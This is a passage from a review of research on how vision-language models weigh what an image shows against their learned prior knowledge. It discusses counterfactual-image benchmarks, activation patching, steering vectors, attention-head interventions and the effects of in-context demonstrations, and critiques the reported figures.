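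Models sometimes reject a picture because the scene seems impossible. Ling and colleagues found that open models with a reasoning mode dismissed some scenes as absurd or contrary to physical law. But they sampled these errors from runs in which the prompt told models to question whether the scene was physically plausible, which may have encouraged such rejections. They also showed that their images have less visible distortion than those in an older test set. That rules out poor image quality as the cause, but models could still reject a clear image because the scene is unlikely, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger.

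The objection is strongest when a part is missing from the image. In CounterCount, models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. When a photograph shows only three of a dog's legs, the fourth is probably hidden behind another. "Four" would therefore be right for most photographs of dogs, but it was wrong for these images because the researchers had checked that the altered areas were in full view.

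## How the model chooses between evidence and memory

When a model answers that a five-legged puma has four legs, information about the fifth leg may not have reached the language model, or it may have arrived and had no effect on the answer. A better vision encoder would help only in the first case. The second requires changing how the language model weighs the picture against its learned prior.

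### Whether the odd detail reaches the language model

Li and colleagues looked for lost details by trying to redraw pictures from a model's internal values. They used three small open models that rarely gave the true leg count for the altered animals in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They took only the values at the image tokens after the last layer of each model. An added network passed these values to an image generator, which drew a new picture. They trained the added network and the generator on ordinary photographs, so neither was trained to draw extra legs. They left the multimodal model unchanged.

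Two annotators then counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. They found the unusual number in 97.8% of the pictures for Gemma-4-E2B and Qwen3.5-4B, and in 93.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In similar tests of colour, size and weight, people could identify the altered property in 92% to 98% of the redrawn pictures. Each layer computes its image tokens from those of the layer before, so any information recoverable from the last layer must also have been present in the earlier ones.

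Li and colleagues conclude that the models have the evidence but fail to use it. This is convincing for colour but less so for legs. A leg can be redrawn from its shape and position alone, and the image tokens can contain those without containing the number of legs. The models may still have had to count them.

Larger models also seem to register the colours they fail to report. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten models of up to 72 billion parameters on recoloured objects such as a blue banana. They measured how much each model's internal values differed between the recoloured picture and a normal one. The difference was about as large when the model favoured the usual colour as when it favoured the colour shown, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. Their evidence about what decides the answer is weaker. Across seven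 models, the gap between the two answers at the final layer correlated at 0.85 with how often the model favoured the colour shown. But they defined "favoured" by which answer led at the final layer, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

An answer that researchers can read from a model's middle layers may also play no part in its final answer. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) studied yes-or-no questions, many about whether an object was in a picture. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's last output step to an earlier layer. Across three models, the correct answer led in at least one middle layer in 68% to 91% of errors on the object questions. Copying in middle-layer values from another example almost never corrected an error, and Zhang concludes that the readable answer had no causal role.

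The experiment is too weak to show this. The copied values came from examples with the opposite correct answer, so any effect would have pushed the model towards the wrong answer it was already giving. The correct answer's early lead may not have reflected the picture either, because the middle layers may simply favour "yes". When the model wrongly answered "no", "yes" had nearly always led in a middle layer, but when it wrongly answered "yes", "no" had led less than 5% of the time. The general caution still applies to every result below that relies on the logit lens alone.

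### Using and ignoring the picture on demand

A model that has the evidence must still use it when told to and ignore it when told not to. WhatIfVis, Li and colleagues' set of counterfactual images and matching sentences, tests this with 3,049 items of five types. The model is told either to consider only the picture or sentence, or to ignore it. About half the items are "spatial-temporal", which ask what surrounds or characterises something. The rest concern colour, relative size, the number of parts, and relative weight, which the pictures show on a balance.

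The table gives average pair accuracy for six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. The figures for size are derived from the published averages.

| Type | Items | Premise as picture | Premise as sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 282 | 32.8% | 49.1% |
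| Spatial-temporal | 1,537 | 20.8% | 50.0% |
| Size | 773 | about 17% | about 28% |
| Number of parts | 390 | 2.8% | 60.4% |
| Weight | 67 | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| Average of the five types | | 14.7% | 43.4% |

On colour and size, the models tended to err by following the picture even when told to ignore it, and on the other three types they tended to err by relying on prior knowledge.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 1,136 spatial-temporal items, using both instructions. Average pair accuracy with pictures rose to 52.7%. Accuracy on colour, which the training did not include, rose to nearly 80%, so the models had learned something more general than how to describe surroundings. Accuracy improved much less on leg counts and other numbers, and barely changed on weight.

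Li and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the extra step these questions require. A model can read a colour directly from the picture, but it has to count legs, or work out from a tilted balance that the pencil outweighs the basketball. Fine-tuning taught the models to act on what they had already extracted from a picture, which doesn't help when they haven't yet extracted the answer. The test also didn't let the models write out their reasoning, which is where they might have done the counting.

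The same explanation accounts for much of the advantage of sentences over pictures. When a sentence gives the number of legs, the model can repeat a word from the prompt instead of counting. The gap between picture and sentence is therefore widest for numbers, at 58 points, and much narrower for colour, at 16. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat the sentence scores as an upper bound.

Larger models had wider gaps. In the Qwen3.5 family, the gap grew from 18 points at 4 billion parameters to 56 at 9 billion. Fine-tuning did not close the gap. When told to ignore pictures or sentences, the fine-tuned models did so about equally well (88.4% and 92.9%), but they followed only 62.5% of pictures, compared with 93.3% of sentences.

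### Finding the choice and setting it by hand

Activation patching is a way to find which internal values cause an answer. The researchers run a model twice on the same picture and question, once with each instruction, and store the values from both runs. They then repeat one run (the target), replacing some of its values with those from the other (the source). If the answer switches to the source's answer, the values copied from the source were enough to cause the switch.

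Li and colleagues patched the output of the attention layers at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They used the fine-tuned models because the original ones followed both instructions on too few items. In all six models, patching a band of neighbouring layers in the middle or upper part of the network was enough to switch the answer. The widest band covered 12 layers.

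They next looked for a single direction within those values that encodes the choice. The method comes from *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), a study of text-only models. In models that were good at following or ignoring a text on request, the two instructions corresponded to two distinct values along one direction, and in poor ones they did not. To find the direction, Li and colleagues exchanged only the part of the values that lay along a candidate direction u, and adjusted u until the exchange produced the source's answer. The direction can then replace the instruction:

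h′ = h − (u · h)u + c u

Here h is the list of values at the last position, u is a vector of length 1, and u · h measures how far h extends along u. The formula replaces that amount with a fixed number c and leaves the part of h at right angles to u unchanged. Setting c to different values can make the model follow either the picture or the prior.

With this steering vector and no instruction in the prompt, the original models reached 37.7% pair accuracy on pictures, compared with the 14.7% they reached with instructions. A random direction gave 5.9%. A vector that did nothing would leave the model's preference unchanged and score zero, which explains the low score more simply than Li and colleagues' inference that a random direction disrupts the model. The gap between 5.9% and 37.7% shows that the choice of direction matters a great deal.

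It does not show that the model uses that direction. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter control on a related problem, in which a text gives an outdated location for something in a screenshot. For each example, they computed how the outdated text changed a model's internal values compared with an irrelevant text. They then fitted 16 directions to these changes. Partly undoing the changes along those directions corrected 60 of 66 errors across four models. They also fitted new directions after shuffling the examples, so that each comparison mixed values from two different screenshots. The new directions described the real changes less well but still corrected 59 of the 66 errors.

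The original and shuffled edits pointed largely the same way. When Gong and colleagues kept only the part of the shuffled edits at right angles to the original directions, and gave it equal strength, it corrected only 20. Many nearby directions can therefore change an answer, so successful steering is poor evidence of exactly how a model represents the choice.

### Steering colour and size

*Pixels Versus Priors* used a simpler vector and tested each direction of change separately. Its image set, Visual CounterFact, covers 575 objects with a typical colour and 877 size comparisons, each in a normal and an altered version. Some of the objects come from a survey in which people listed the properties of everyday things, and an object qualified if at least 30% of respondents named the same colour. The size comparisons pair objects that differ at least tenfold in real size, such as a fly and a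 strawberry, and the altered version shows the smaller object as the larger one.

The vector is the average difference between the model's values for the "this" and "most" questions about the same altered picture:

v = average of (h for "this" − h for "most")

Adding v to the values at the last position, over several layers, pushes the model towards the picture, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the prior. The researchers tested adding v only on items where the model had wrongly followed the prior, and subtracting it only on items where the model had wrongly followed the picture. The table shows how many of those answers changed as intended.

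| Model (7 billion parameters) | Colour: prior to picture | Colour: picture to prior | Size: prior to picture | Size: picture to prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

The abstract's averages, 92.5% for colour and 74.6% for size, cover only the easier direction, from prior to picture. In the other direction the averages are 53% and 42%, which the researchers take as a sign that a prior is difficult to restore once a picture has overridden it. However, the rates for the two directions come from different items. These models rarely misreported the colour of "this" object, and some of those errors were near misses such as gold for orange, so the prior-to-picture answers may have been easy to change.

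### The attention heads that carry the choice

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual attention heads involved in choosing between image and memory, whereas a steering vector changes many parts of a network at once. They paired unfinished sentences with pictures of absurd scenes, such as "The wolf is howling at the" with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma 3 12B gave it nearly 100%. With the pictures added, the models preferred the usual word on only about a quarter of the more than 430 items.

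Applying the logit lens to each head, they picked the 20 that most favoured the usual word and the 20 that most favoured the word suggested by the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture-favouring heads gave about 60% of their attention to image tokens, compared with under 30% for the prior-favouring heads. To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers changed their attention weights at the last position by a factor that depends on a chosen strength λ:

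picture-favouring heads: weight on image tokens × (1 − λ)

prior-favouring heads: weight on text tokens × (1 + λ)

A positive λ raised the share of usual words to 74% for LLaVA-NeXT and 83% for Gemma 3. A negative λ cut LLaVA-NeXT's share to 16%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect. Turning down the picture-favouring heads left accuracy unchanged on ordinary questions about which objects a picture contains, so the model does not need these heads to process pictures in general. The researchers adjusted both groups of heads together, so the experiment doesn't show which group had the larger effect.

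*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* answers that question for colour, using five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. The researchers patched one head at a time between the runs for its two questions, which ask what colour an object is "here" or "usually". They scored each head by how much of the difference between the runs it carried:

R = (D patched − D target) / (D source − D target)

D is the model's score for the usual colour minus its score for the colour shown. For example, D might be 4 when the question says "usually" and −6 when it says "here". If patching a head from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers D from 4 to −1, then R is (−1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.5, which means that patching the head produces half of the difference between the two runs.

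Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads stood out, most of them in the second half of the network. The researchers then switched off all the heads that had moved the answer towards the source in both directions. On questions about the usual colour, 68% to 96% of answers changed from the usual colour to the colour shown. On questions about the colour shown, only 0.8% to 7.5% changed. They conclude that the model answers from the picture by default, and that a few heads must override this for it to answer from memory.

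Most of these heads do not produce the colour word themselves. When the researchers projected each head's output onto the vocabulary, only a few late "writing" heads regularly had the competing colour among their top 20 words. The earlier "routing" heads affect where information flows. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, they attend less to the picture when the question contains "usually". In PaliGemma, they attend to it about equally for both questions but pass on different information.

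The heads may only help the model register the word "usually", rather than settle a conflict between seeing and knowing. The two runs differ only in the wording of the question, so the method will find any head that does this. A model that lost that word would name the colour shown, which is what happened. The researchers acknowledge this problem and tried a second comparison, which kept the question fixed and changed the picture. The heads it identified overlapped strongly with the first set, but switching them off changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of answers about the colour shown. Answers from the picture are therefore less robust than the main result suggests, at least in some models.

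The heads are not specific to colour. Repeating the search on scenes like the wolf's, with 17 to 33 usable items per model, found most or all of the original heads again, from 20 of 24 in one model to 12 of 12 in another. Switching off the heads found in this second search changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on prior knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the picture, although for LLaVA-NeXT the difference between the two rates could have been chance.

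### Why the picture wins in some studies and the prior in others

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* describes a network that favours the picture, whereas the studies of extra legs and changed logos found models that favour prior knowledge. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked.

| Altered property | Question | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | What colour is "this" object? | Three 7B models, 2025 | Colour shown: 82% to 84% |
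| Colour | What colour are "most" such objects? | The same three | Usual colour: 38% to 47% |
| Scene | None, only a sentence to complete | LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Gemma 3 12B | Usual word preferred: 24% to 27% |
| Extra leg | How many legs does it have? | Five leading models of early 2025 | Number shown: 2% |

Asking about an animal's usual colour can only reveal the mistake of giving the colour in the picture, while asking about the colour in the picture can only reveal the mistake of giving the usual one. A study therefore needs to ask both questions about the same items before it can claim that models rely on the picture or on memory "by default".

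The property being asked about matters as well as the wording. Models do well on "What colour is this?" and badly on "How many legs?", although both ask about the picture. WhatIfVis shows this most clearly, because the same six models received the same two instructions throughout, yet tended to follow the picture on colour and the prior on number. A colour is available as soon as the model recognises the object, but a count takes further work, and the usual number is available before that work is done. The evidence on size is less reliable. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", the answers agreed with the earlier ones only about half the time, so the models may have been responding to the keyword.

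Models also differ from one another, even on the same pictures. Judged by their final-layer scores, the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' study favoured the colour shown in 58% (InternVL2) to 96% (LLaVA-OneVision) of cases. Size helped the weaker models, with Qwen2-VL rising from 75% at 7 billion parameters to 96% at 72 billion. But larger models were also better at disregarding the picture when they needed to. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, the share of correct answers about the usual colour of a recoloured object rose from 17.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 55.7% for the 7-billion one. Greater size seems to make a model better at answering the question as posed, rather than more inclined to favour either the picture or memory.

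The studies also disagree about whether the prior or the picture takes effect first inside the network. *Pixels Versus Priors* reports that models start with the prior answer and switch to the picture's in the middle-to-late layers. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports that the picture's influence appears first and the prior's 3 to 19 layers later. The first finding rests on the logit lens, and the switch was far from universal. When the question asked about most objects of a kind, the leading colour changed at some layer in 58% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. The second finding rests on patching and deserves more weight because patching measures effects on the answer. However, it covers only the last position and only items that the model answered correctly both ways. Stored facts can also enter much earlier, at the image tokens, as they do when a model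 is slow to connect a pictured building with its name.

Patching results depend on where the researchers patch and what they change. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied values from a run with a normal banana into a run with a blue one. Copying only the last position changed at most 1% of answers to the usual colour, while copying every position changed 60% to 84%. They conclude that patching the last position, a standard method for text-only models, fails for models that take images. Yet *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* used it successfully, patching later layers and changing the question instead of the picture. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues probably patched a layer where the colour had not yet reached the last position. Their result from copying every position is also weak evidence of how a model resolves a conflict, because replacing all the image tokens of a blue banana with those of a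 yellow one is close to showing the model a different picture.

### Choosing which source to trust

If a few attention heads determine which source the model follows, a user who knows which source is reliable could adjust those heads to favour it. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Modality Preference* for pictures and accompanying texts that disagree. They run a model on the picture alone and on the text alone, then patch each head's output from those runs into a run with both. They select heads whose output from the picture run moves the answer towards the picture and whose output from the text run moves it towards the text. Ten examples were enough to choose 30 heads out of more than 1,000.

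In those heads, they change the attention scores before softmax turns them into weights:

tokens of the trusted source: new score = old score + αc

tokens of the other source: new score = old score − αc

Here c is a head's measured influence, scaled so that the strongest head is close to 1, and α sets the overall strength. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,000 conflicting pairs from the MC² set.

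| Method | Picture's answer, when the picture is trusted | Text's answer, when the text is trusted |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 61.1% | 64.6% |
| Earlier steering-vector method | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| 30 random heads | 47.5% | 44.6% |
| All heads | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| The 30 chosen heads | 79.5% | 86.8% |

The same heads also worked on three other test sets for all four models that Pan and colleagues tried. They gave much firmer control than the instruction did and, unlike most of the vectors above, worked about equally well in both directions.

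With α at 30, as in these tests, the strongest head's weight on a trusted token grows by a factor of e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, relative to an untrusted one, so that head in effect puts almost no weight on the untrusted source. Removing that source from the prompt would work slightly better than this method on this set, since the model scored 85.4% with the picture alone and 87.9% with the text alone. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that removal is a strong alternative when one source is known to be right.

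Keeping both sources helps when they agree. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 94.5% when the text matched the picture. Pan and colleagues therefore added a version that compares the model's predictions from the picture alone and from the text alone, and intervenes strongly only when they differ. This version kept most of the benefit of agreement but required extra runs for every question.

Their results also show that a model's preference between picture and text can shift easily without any intervention. Heavily blurring the pictures lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 85.4% to 65.1% when it was given the picture alone. When a conflicting text was present, the same blurring cut the share of answers that followed the picture from 47.3% to 3.2%. On another test set, MMCD, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered that share from 93% to 38% for the same model but raised it from 7% to 79% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

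All of this concerns two sources that are both in the prompt. A learned prior has no tokens of its own, so researchers can't lower its attention scores when it is wrong or run the model without it. When a picture conflicts with memory, the nearest equivalent is to adjust the heads that Ortu and colleagues found, which changes how much the model takes from the picture but leaves the stored knowledge unchanged.

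## Worked examples in the prompt

Anyone who uses a model can add demonstrations to a prompt, though most people can't adjust the model's attention heads. The demonstrations might be a few pictures of animals with unusual numbers of legs, each labeled with the correct count. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from such examples with no change to its weights.

Wang and colleagues add worked examples to the prompt to find out why models say a three-legged peacock has two legs. If a few examples correct the answer, the model could presumably already count the legs, but its learned prior interfered. If the error persists, the model probably can't count them reliably.

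### Examples that direct a model to the picture

Their October 2026 study has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, telling which way an object faces, and telling where one object is in relation to another. The main test has 650 ordinary images alongside the 510 altered ones.

A prompt contains up to 32 demonstrations of the same task, with each possible answer appearing about equally often. Where possible, half the demonstrations use ordinary images and half use altered ones. The researchers drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and averaged the results.

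Two control versions use drawn shapes. In the "simple" version, the model might count circles, which have no usual number. The "no-prior" version replaces "circles" with "target shapes", and the model must work out from the demonstrations which shapes to count. Without demonstrations the question is ambiguous, so even a large gain from adding them is weak evidence about priors.

Demonstrations seem to teach the larger Qwen3-VL models more than the form of the answer, since learning only the form should raise accuracy about equally on ordinary and altered images. Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 percentage points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones, where its starting accuracy of 86.9% left room to improve. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters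 gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered images.

The 235B model's largest gain, 39.8 points, came on the altered images in the direction task. Part of this gain may have come from the demonstrations making the model more likely to answer "up" or "down".

Wang and colleagues also report gains for models of about 30 billion parameters from five families. The last column below is calculated from their results for the five tasks, weighted by the number of images in each.

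| Model | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | Reported gain (points) | Gain implied by the five tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% | 15.5 | 2.3 |

The last two columns agree only for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. InternVL3.5 gained at most 6.2 points on any task, so it can't have gained 18.3 overall. Qwen2.5-VL gained at most 4.4 points on any task, and both families stayed at about 30% on leg counting. There is therefore good evidence of a sizeable gain for three of the five families.

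Even a real gain may not come from overcoming a prior. Gemma-4 gained 34.4 points on counting legs, but it also gained 29.4 on counting circles, where no prior could mislead it, so much of its improvement may come from learning what the task requires. Qwen3-VL 32B gained 20.7 points on legs and 1.8 on circles, which is clearer evidence of overcoming a prior.

The gains depend on the demonstration images, not just on the longer prompt. With greedy decoding, Qwen3-VL 32B counted legs correctly 32.1% of the time with no demonstrations and 54.4% with 16, but only 28.4% when the demonstration images were blank. Shuffling the labels of 32 demonstrations in the simple version cut the 235B model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5% and left the 2B model's almost unchanged. Evidently the large model relies on the match between images and labels, while the small one hardly uses it.

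Demonstrations also helped when the prompt directly reminded the model of the prior. Adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy by 4 points when the prompt had no demonstrations, but 16 demonstrations still raised it by 22 points.

### A shift from recalling to looking

Wang and colleagues explain the gains with their formula, a sum over methods such as looking and recalling:

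p(answer | question, demonstrations) = Σ p(answer | question, method) × p(method | question, demonstrations)

Demonstrations change how likely the model is to use each method, but not the methods themselves. The idea goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, they proposed that a language model uses the examples in a prompt to infer a hidden concept the examples share. They trained small networks on synthetic documents built around such concepts, and the networks could then learn from examples in a prompt.

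As an invented example, suppose a model is nine times as likely to recall as to look, and each demonstration with an odd animal doubles the odds of looking. Four demonstrations raise those odds from 1:9 to 16:9, so the chance that the model looks rises from 10% to 16/25, or 64%. If looking always gives the right count for an altered image and recalling never does, accuracy on altered images also rises from 10% to 64%.

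Only examples that conflict with prior knowledge can change the odds between these two methods. A normal dog labelled "4" fits both methods equally well, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many normal dogs the prompt contains. A five-legged dog labelled "5" changes the odds because it fits only the method of looking at the image.

Demonstrations of counting circles should help too, because a model has no usual number of circles to recall. The results roughly matched this prediction. With 16 demonstrations of counting drawn shapes, Qwen3-VL 32B counted animals' legs correctly 43.5% of the time, about halfway between its scores with no demonstrations and with counting demonstrations that used animals. Demonstrations of naming animals' colours raised its score only to 34.6%, and demonstrations of naming shapes' colours lowered it to 20.2%.

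Steady doubling is probably too simple. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence from N examples as growing in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is above zero:

log odds after N examples = log odds at the start + k × N^(1−α)

Here k sets how much the examples count. Steady doubling corresponds to α = 0. With a larger α, later examples add less than earlier ones, so a model might need many more than four examples to reach the same odds.

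The Princeton results fit the mixture formula but do not establish it, since nobody measured the probabilities of the methods directly. Demonstrations may also help by clarifying that the question is about the animal in the picture, not its species. Instructions that clarified this raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 points in the earlier tests of altered images, though on different models, so clarification is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

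Demonstrations that lead a model to count instead of relying on recall can lower its accuracy on ordinary images if it sometimes miscounts. Suppose they move a share d of questions from recall to counting, and the model counts correctly with probability c. Accuracy on altered images then rises by d × c, and accuracy on ordinary images falls by d × (1 − c), because recall would have given the right answer there. Wang and colleagues report this pattern for leg counting. Qwen3-VL 32B gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, while the 235B model gained 29.4 and lost 6.3. Both pairs of figures would fit a model that counts correctly about 82% of the time.

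However, their other figures imply the opposite. The leg-counting set has 90 ordinary and 110 altered images. The 32B model's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 53.7% overall and from 4.2% to 35.8% on the altered images. These figures imply that its accuracy on ordinary images also rose, from about 68% to 76%. The reported drop in accuracy on ordinary images in the counting task may therefore be an error.

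### What happens inside the model

To see what the demonstrations change, Wang and colleagues used a method that matches each visual token with the words closest to it in meaning. They called tokens that matched "peacock" prior cues and tokens that matched "leg" grounding cues. With 16 demonstrations, attention to prior cues fell and attention to grounding cues rose in all four models they examined. In Qwen3-VL 32B, the average prior-cue token's share of attention fell by 0.0029, and the average grounding-cue token's share rose by 0.0012. These shifts are large, since an even spread over the picture's 256 tokens would give each token 0.0039.

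The researchers then removed the demonstrations and blocked the prior cues while the model generated its answer. The table compares blocking the cues with blocking the same number of other tokens chosen at random.

| Model and task | No change | Random tokens blocked | Prior cues blocked | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, legs | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, animal colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
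| Gemma-4 31B, legs | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-4 31B, animal colour | 82.5% | 82.5% | 91.7% | 92.8% |

Recognising the animal evidently causes some of the errors. Blocking the prior cues helped far more than the earlier attempts to increase attention to the counted parts, which gained about 3 points on a different set of altered images. This suggests that hiding the animal's identity helps a model more than directing its attention to the legs. On ordinary images, however, blocking the same cues lowered leg-counting accuracy by 4.7 points.

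Demonstrations did not give a model an ability it lacked. They helped less with altered animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. The researchers also tested counting on 450 pictures of 8 to 16 drawn shapes, where prior knowledge about animals plays no part. Demonstrations had an erratic effect on these pictures, and for some numbers of shapes, including 10 and 15, accuracy was lower with them than without. This fits the mixture formula, because counting more often does little for a model that counts badly.

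Accuracy also depends heavily on which examples the prompt contains. Across the ten sets of 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on legs had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. *UniICL* (2026), which covers a wider range of tasks, similarly concludes that the choice of demonstrations matters far more than their number.

### When demonstrations make a model worse

Some of the smaller models in the Princeton study did much worse with demonstrations. Qwen3.5 4B counted circles correctly 95.0% of the time without demonstrations and 23.3% of the time with 16. The researchers suggest that prompts of more than 100,000 tokens may be the cause. But they also give a figure of 256 tokens per image for Qwen3-VL, at which 16 images would take only about 4,000 tokens. Prompt length therefore seems an unlikely cause unless Qwen3.5 encodes images very differently.

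*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) studied such declines in 11 open models of up to 11 billion parameters and four commercial ones. The models sorted photographs of everyday things, pictures of clothing or drawn shapes into four classes, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy. Every demonstration in the main test paired an image with its correct, ordinary name.

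Qwen2-VL-2B classified 94% of the photographs correctly with no demonstrations, 43% with one and 38% with 64. It always replied with one of the four class names, so the decline did not come from badly formatted answers. A long prompt did not cause it either, since most of the drop occurred with just one demonstration.

With one demonstration in the prompt, the model mostly copied that demonstration's label, giving it as the answer 83% of the time. The label is right for only about a quarter of the test pictures. Even if every other answer were right, accuracy would be about 42% (25% + 17%), almost exactly what Rostami observed.

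Rostami attributes the collapse to demonstrations that conflict with a strong prior, but the main test labels a cat "cat", so its demonstrations agree with what the model knows. The result shows that demonstrations can distract a model from the picture it has to classify, which is a different problem from a learned prior that is hard to override.

To test whether models could learn something new, Rostami replaced the class names with arbitrary words such as "alpha". No model can recall from training that a cat is an "alpha", so a score well above 25% requires learning the labels from the demonstrations. The table gives accuracy on photographs, first with no demonstrations and then with 16 for the Qwen2-VL models or 8 for the others.

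| Model | Ordinary names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |

SmolVLM-2B largely kept its accuracy on ordinary names but learned almost nothing from the invented ones. Resisting collapse and learning a new rule are therefore separate abilities, and a test with only ordinary names would not show the difference. The division between models that collapse and models that resist is loose, since Rostami counts Qwen2-VL-7B as resistant even though it lost 17 points.

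By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned the invented names, but its accuracy on ordinary names fell from 88% to 12% with four demonstrations before partly recovering. This result comes from a single run on at most 40 pictures. Rostami found that the commercial models gave wordy answers but used a stricter one-word prompt only for the invented names, so some of the drop may come from answers that the scoring program could not match to a class. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Amazon models had no comparable drop.

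Stronger models seem to benefit more reliably from demonstrations. *QCalEval* (2026) tests models on plots used to calibrate quantum computers, a subject on which most models have little knowledge. All seven closed models improved with demonstrations. With five demonstrations instead of none, Gemini's score rose from 44 to 85 and Gemma-4-31B's from 49 to 82. Scores for Qwen3.5 and two other open families peaked at one demonstration and then fell, even for larger Qwen models.

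### Repairing the collapse

Rostami tried to repair Qwen2-VL-2B by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights fixed. The adapter could go in the projector or in the early, middle or late layers of the language model. The training task used drawn shapes with invented names.

| Place of the adapter | Accuracy on invented names, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|
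| None | 39% |
| Projector | 91% |
| Early layers | 96% |
| Middle layers | 63% |
| Late layers | 8% |

Without demonstrations, the model with adapters in the projector and early layers still scored below 25%, so the adapters had not simply memorised the names. A single adapter covering the projector and the early and middle layers, trained only on shapes, also raised accuracy from 34% to 71% on photographs and from 18% to 60% on clothing. Two other small models improved too, though InternVL3-2B rose only from 22% to 36% on photographs.

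Rostami concludes that the model fails where it combines the demonstrations' pictures with their labels, not in the late layers that produce the answer. The early adapters' success supports the first claim. The late adapter's failure is harder to interpret, because Rostami describes the training target as the invented name in one place and the true class name in another. An adapter trained to write true names could score close to zero on invented names for that reason alone.

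Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, place the fault later in the process. They gave models the same puzzle in words and in pictures. The models had to find the odd one out among several shapes, and the demonstrations showed whether to go by colour or by shape. With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.4% on the text version and 63.6% on the picture version. The gap was only 4 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

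In the middle layers, attention from each demonstration's label went mainly to the correct object in its picture, even when the model then answered wrongly. Wang and Li infer that the model forms the rule but fails to apply it to the new picture. However, a model could find the odd object in a demonstration without working out the rule. For example, it could attend to a grey star because the label is "grey", without inferring that the rule is about colour.

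In another experiment, spreading the model's attention evenly over all image tokens removed most or all of the benefit of demonstrations, and Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell to zero. But a model that can't focus on any part of a picture would struggle with this puzzle anyway, so the experiment does little to show whether the model failed to learn the rule or could no longer process the image properly.

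### Why swapped labels give a different verdict

Before the Princeton study, researchers often swapped the labels in demonstrations to test whether the demonstrations could override what a multimodal model knows. *From Introspection to Best Practices* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used yes-or-no questions such as "Are there two cats in the image?" and reversed the answer in all eight demonstrations. As in the text-only tests, a model that followed the reversal would score below 50%.

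No model followed the reversal when the demonstrations were chosen at random. When the demonstrations used questions similar to the test question, the open models of the time fell well below 50%. GPT-4o kept giving the true answer, although Wei and colleagues had found that larger text-only models were better at following reversed labels.

The success with similar questions may be another case of copying. The most similar demonstration came right before the test question. If both had the same true answer, a model could give the reversed answer by repeating the one in the demonstration. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o detected the reversal but that its safety training kept it from giving false answers. They did not test this, and the model may equally have failed to detect the reversal.

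These tests require different things of a model, even though all of them use demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Right answer for a new picture | What the model already has | Competing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd animals, correctly counted | Three-legged peacock: "3" | The ability to count | "2" |
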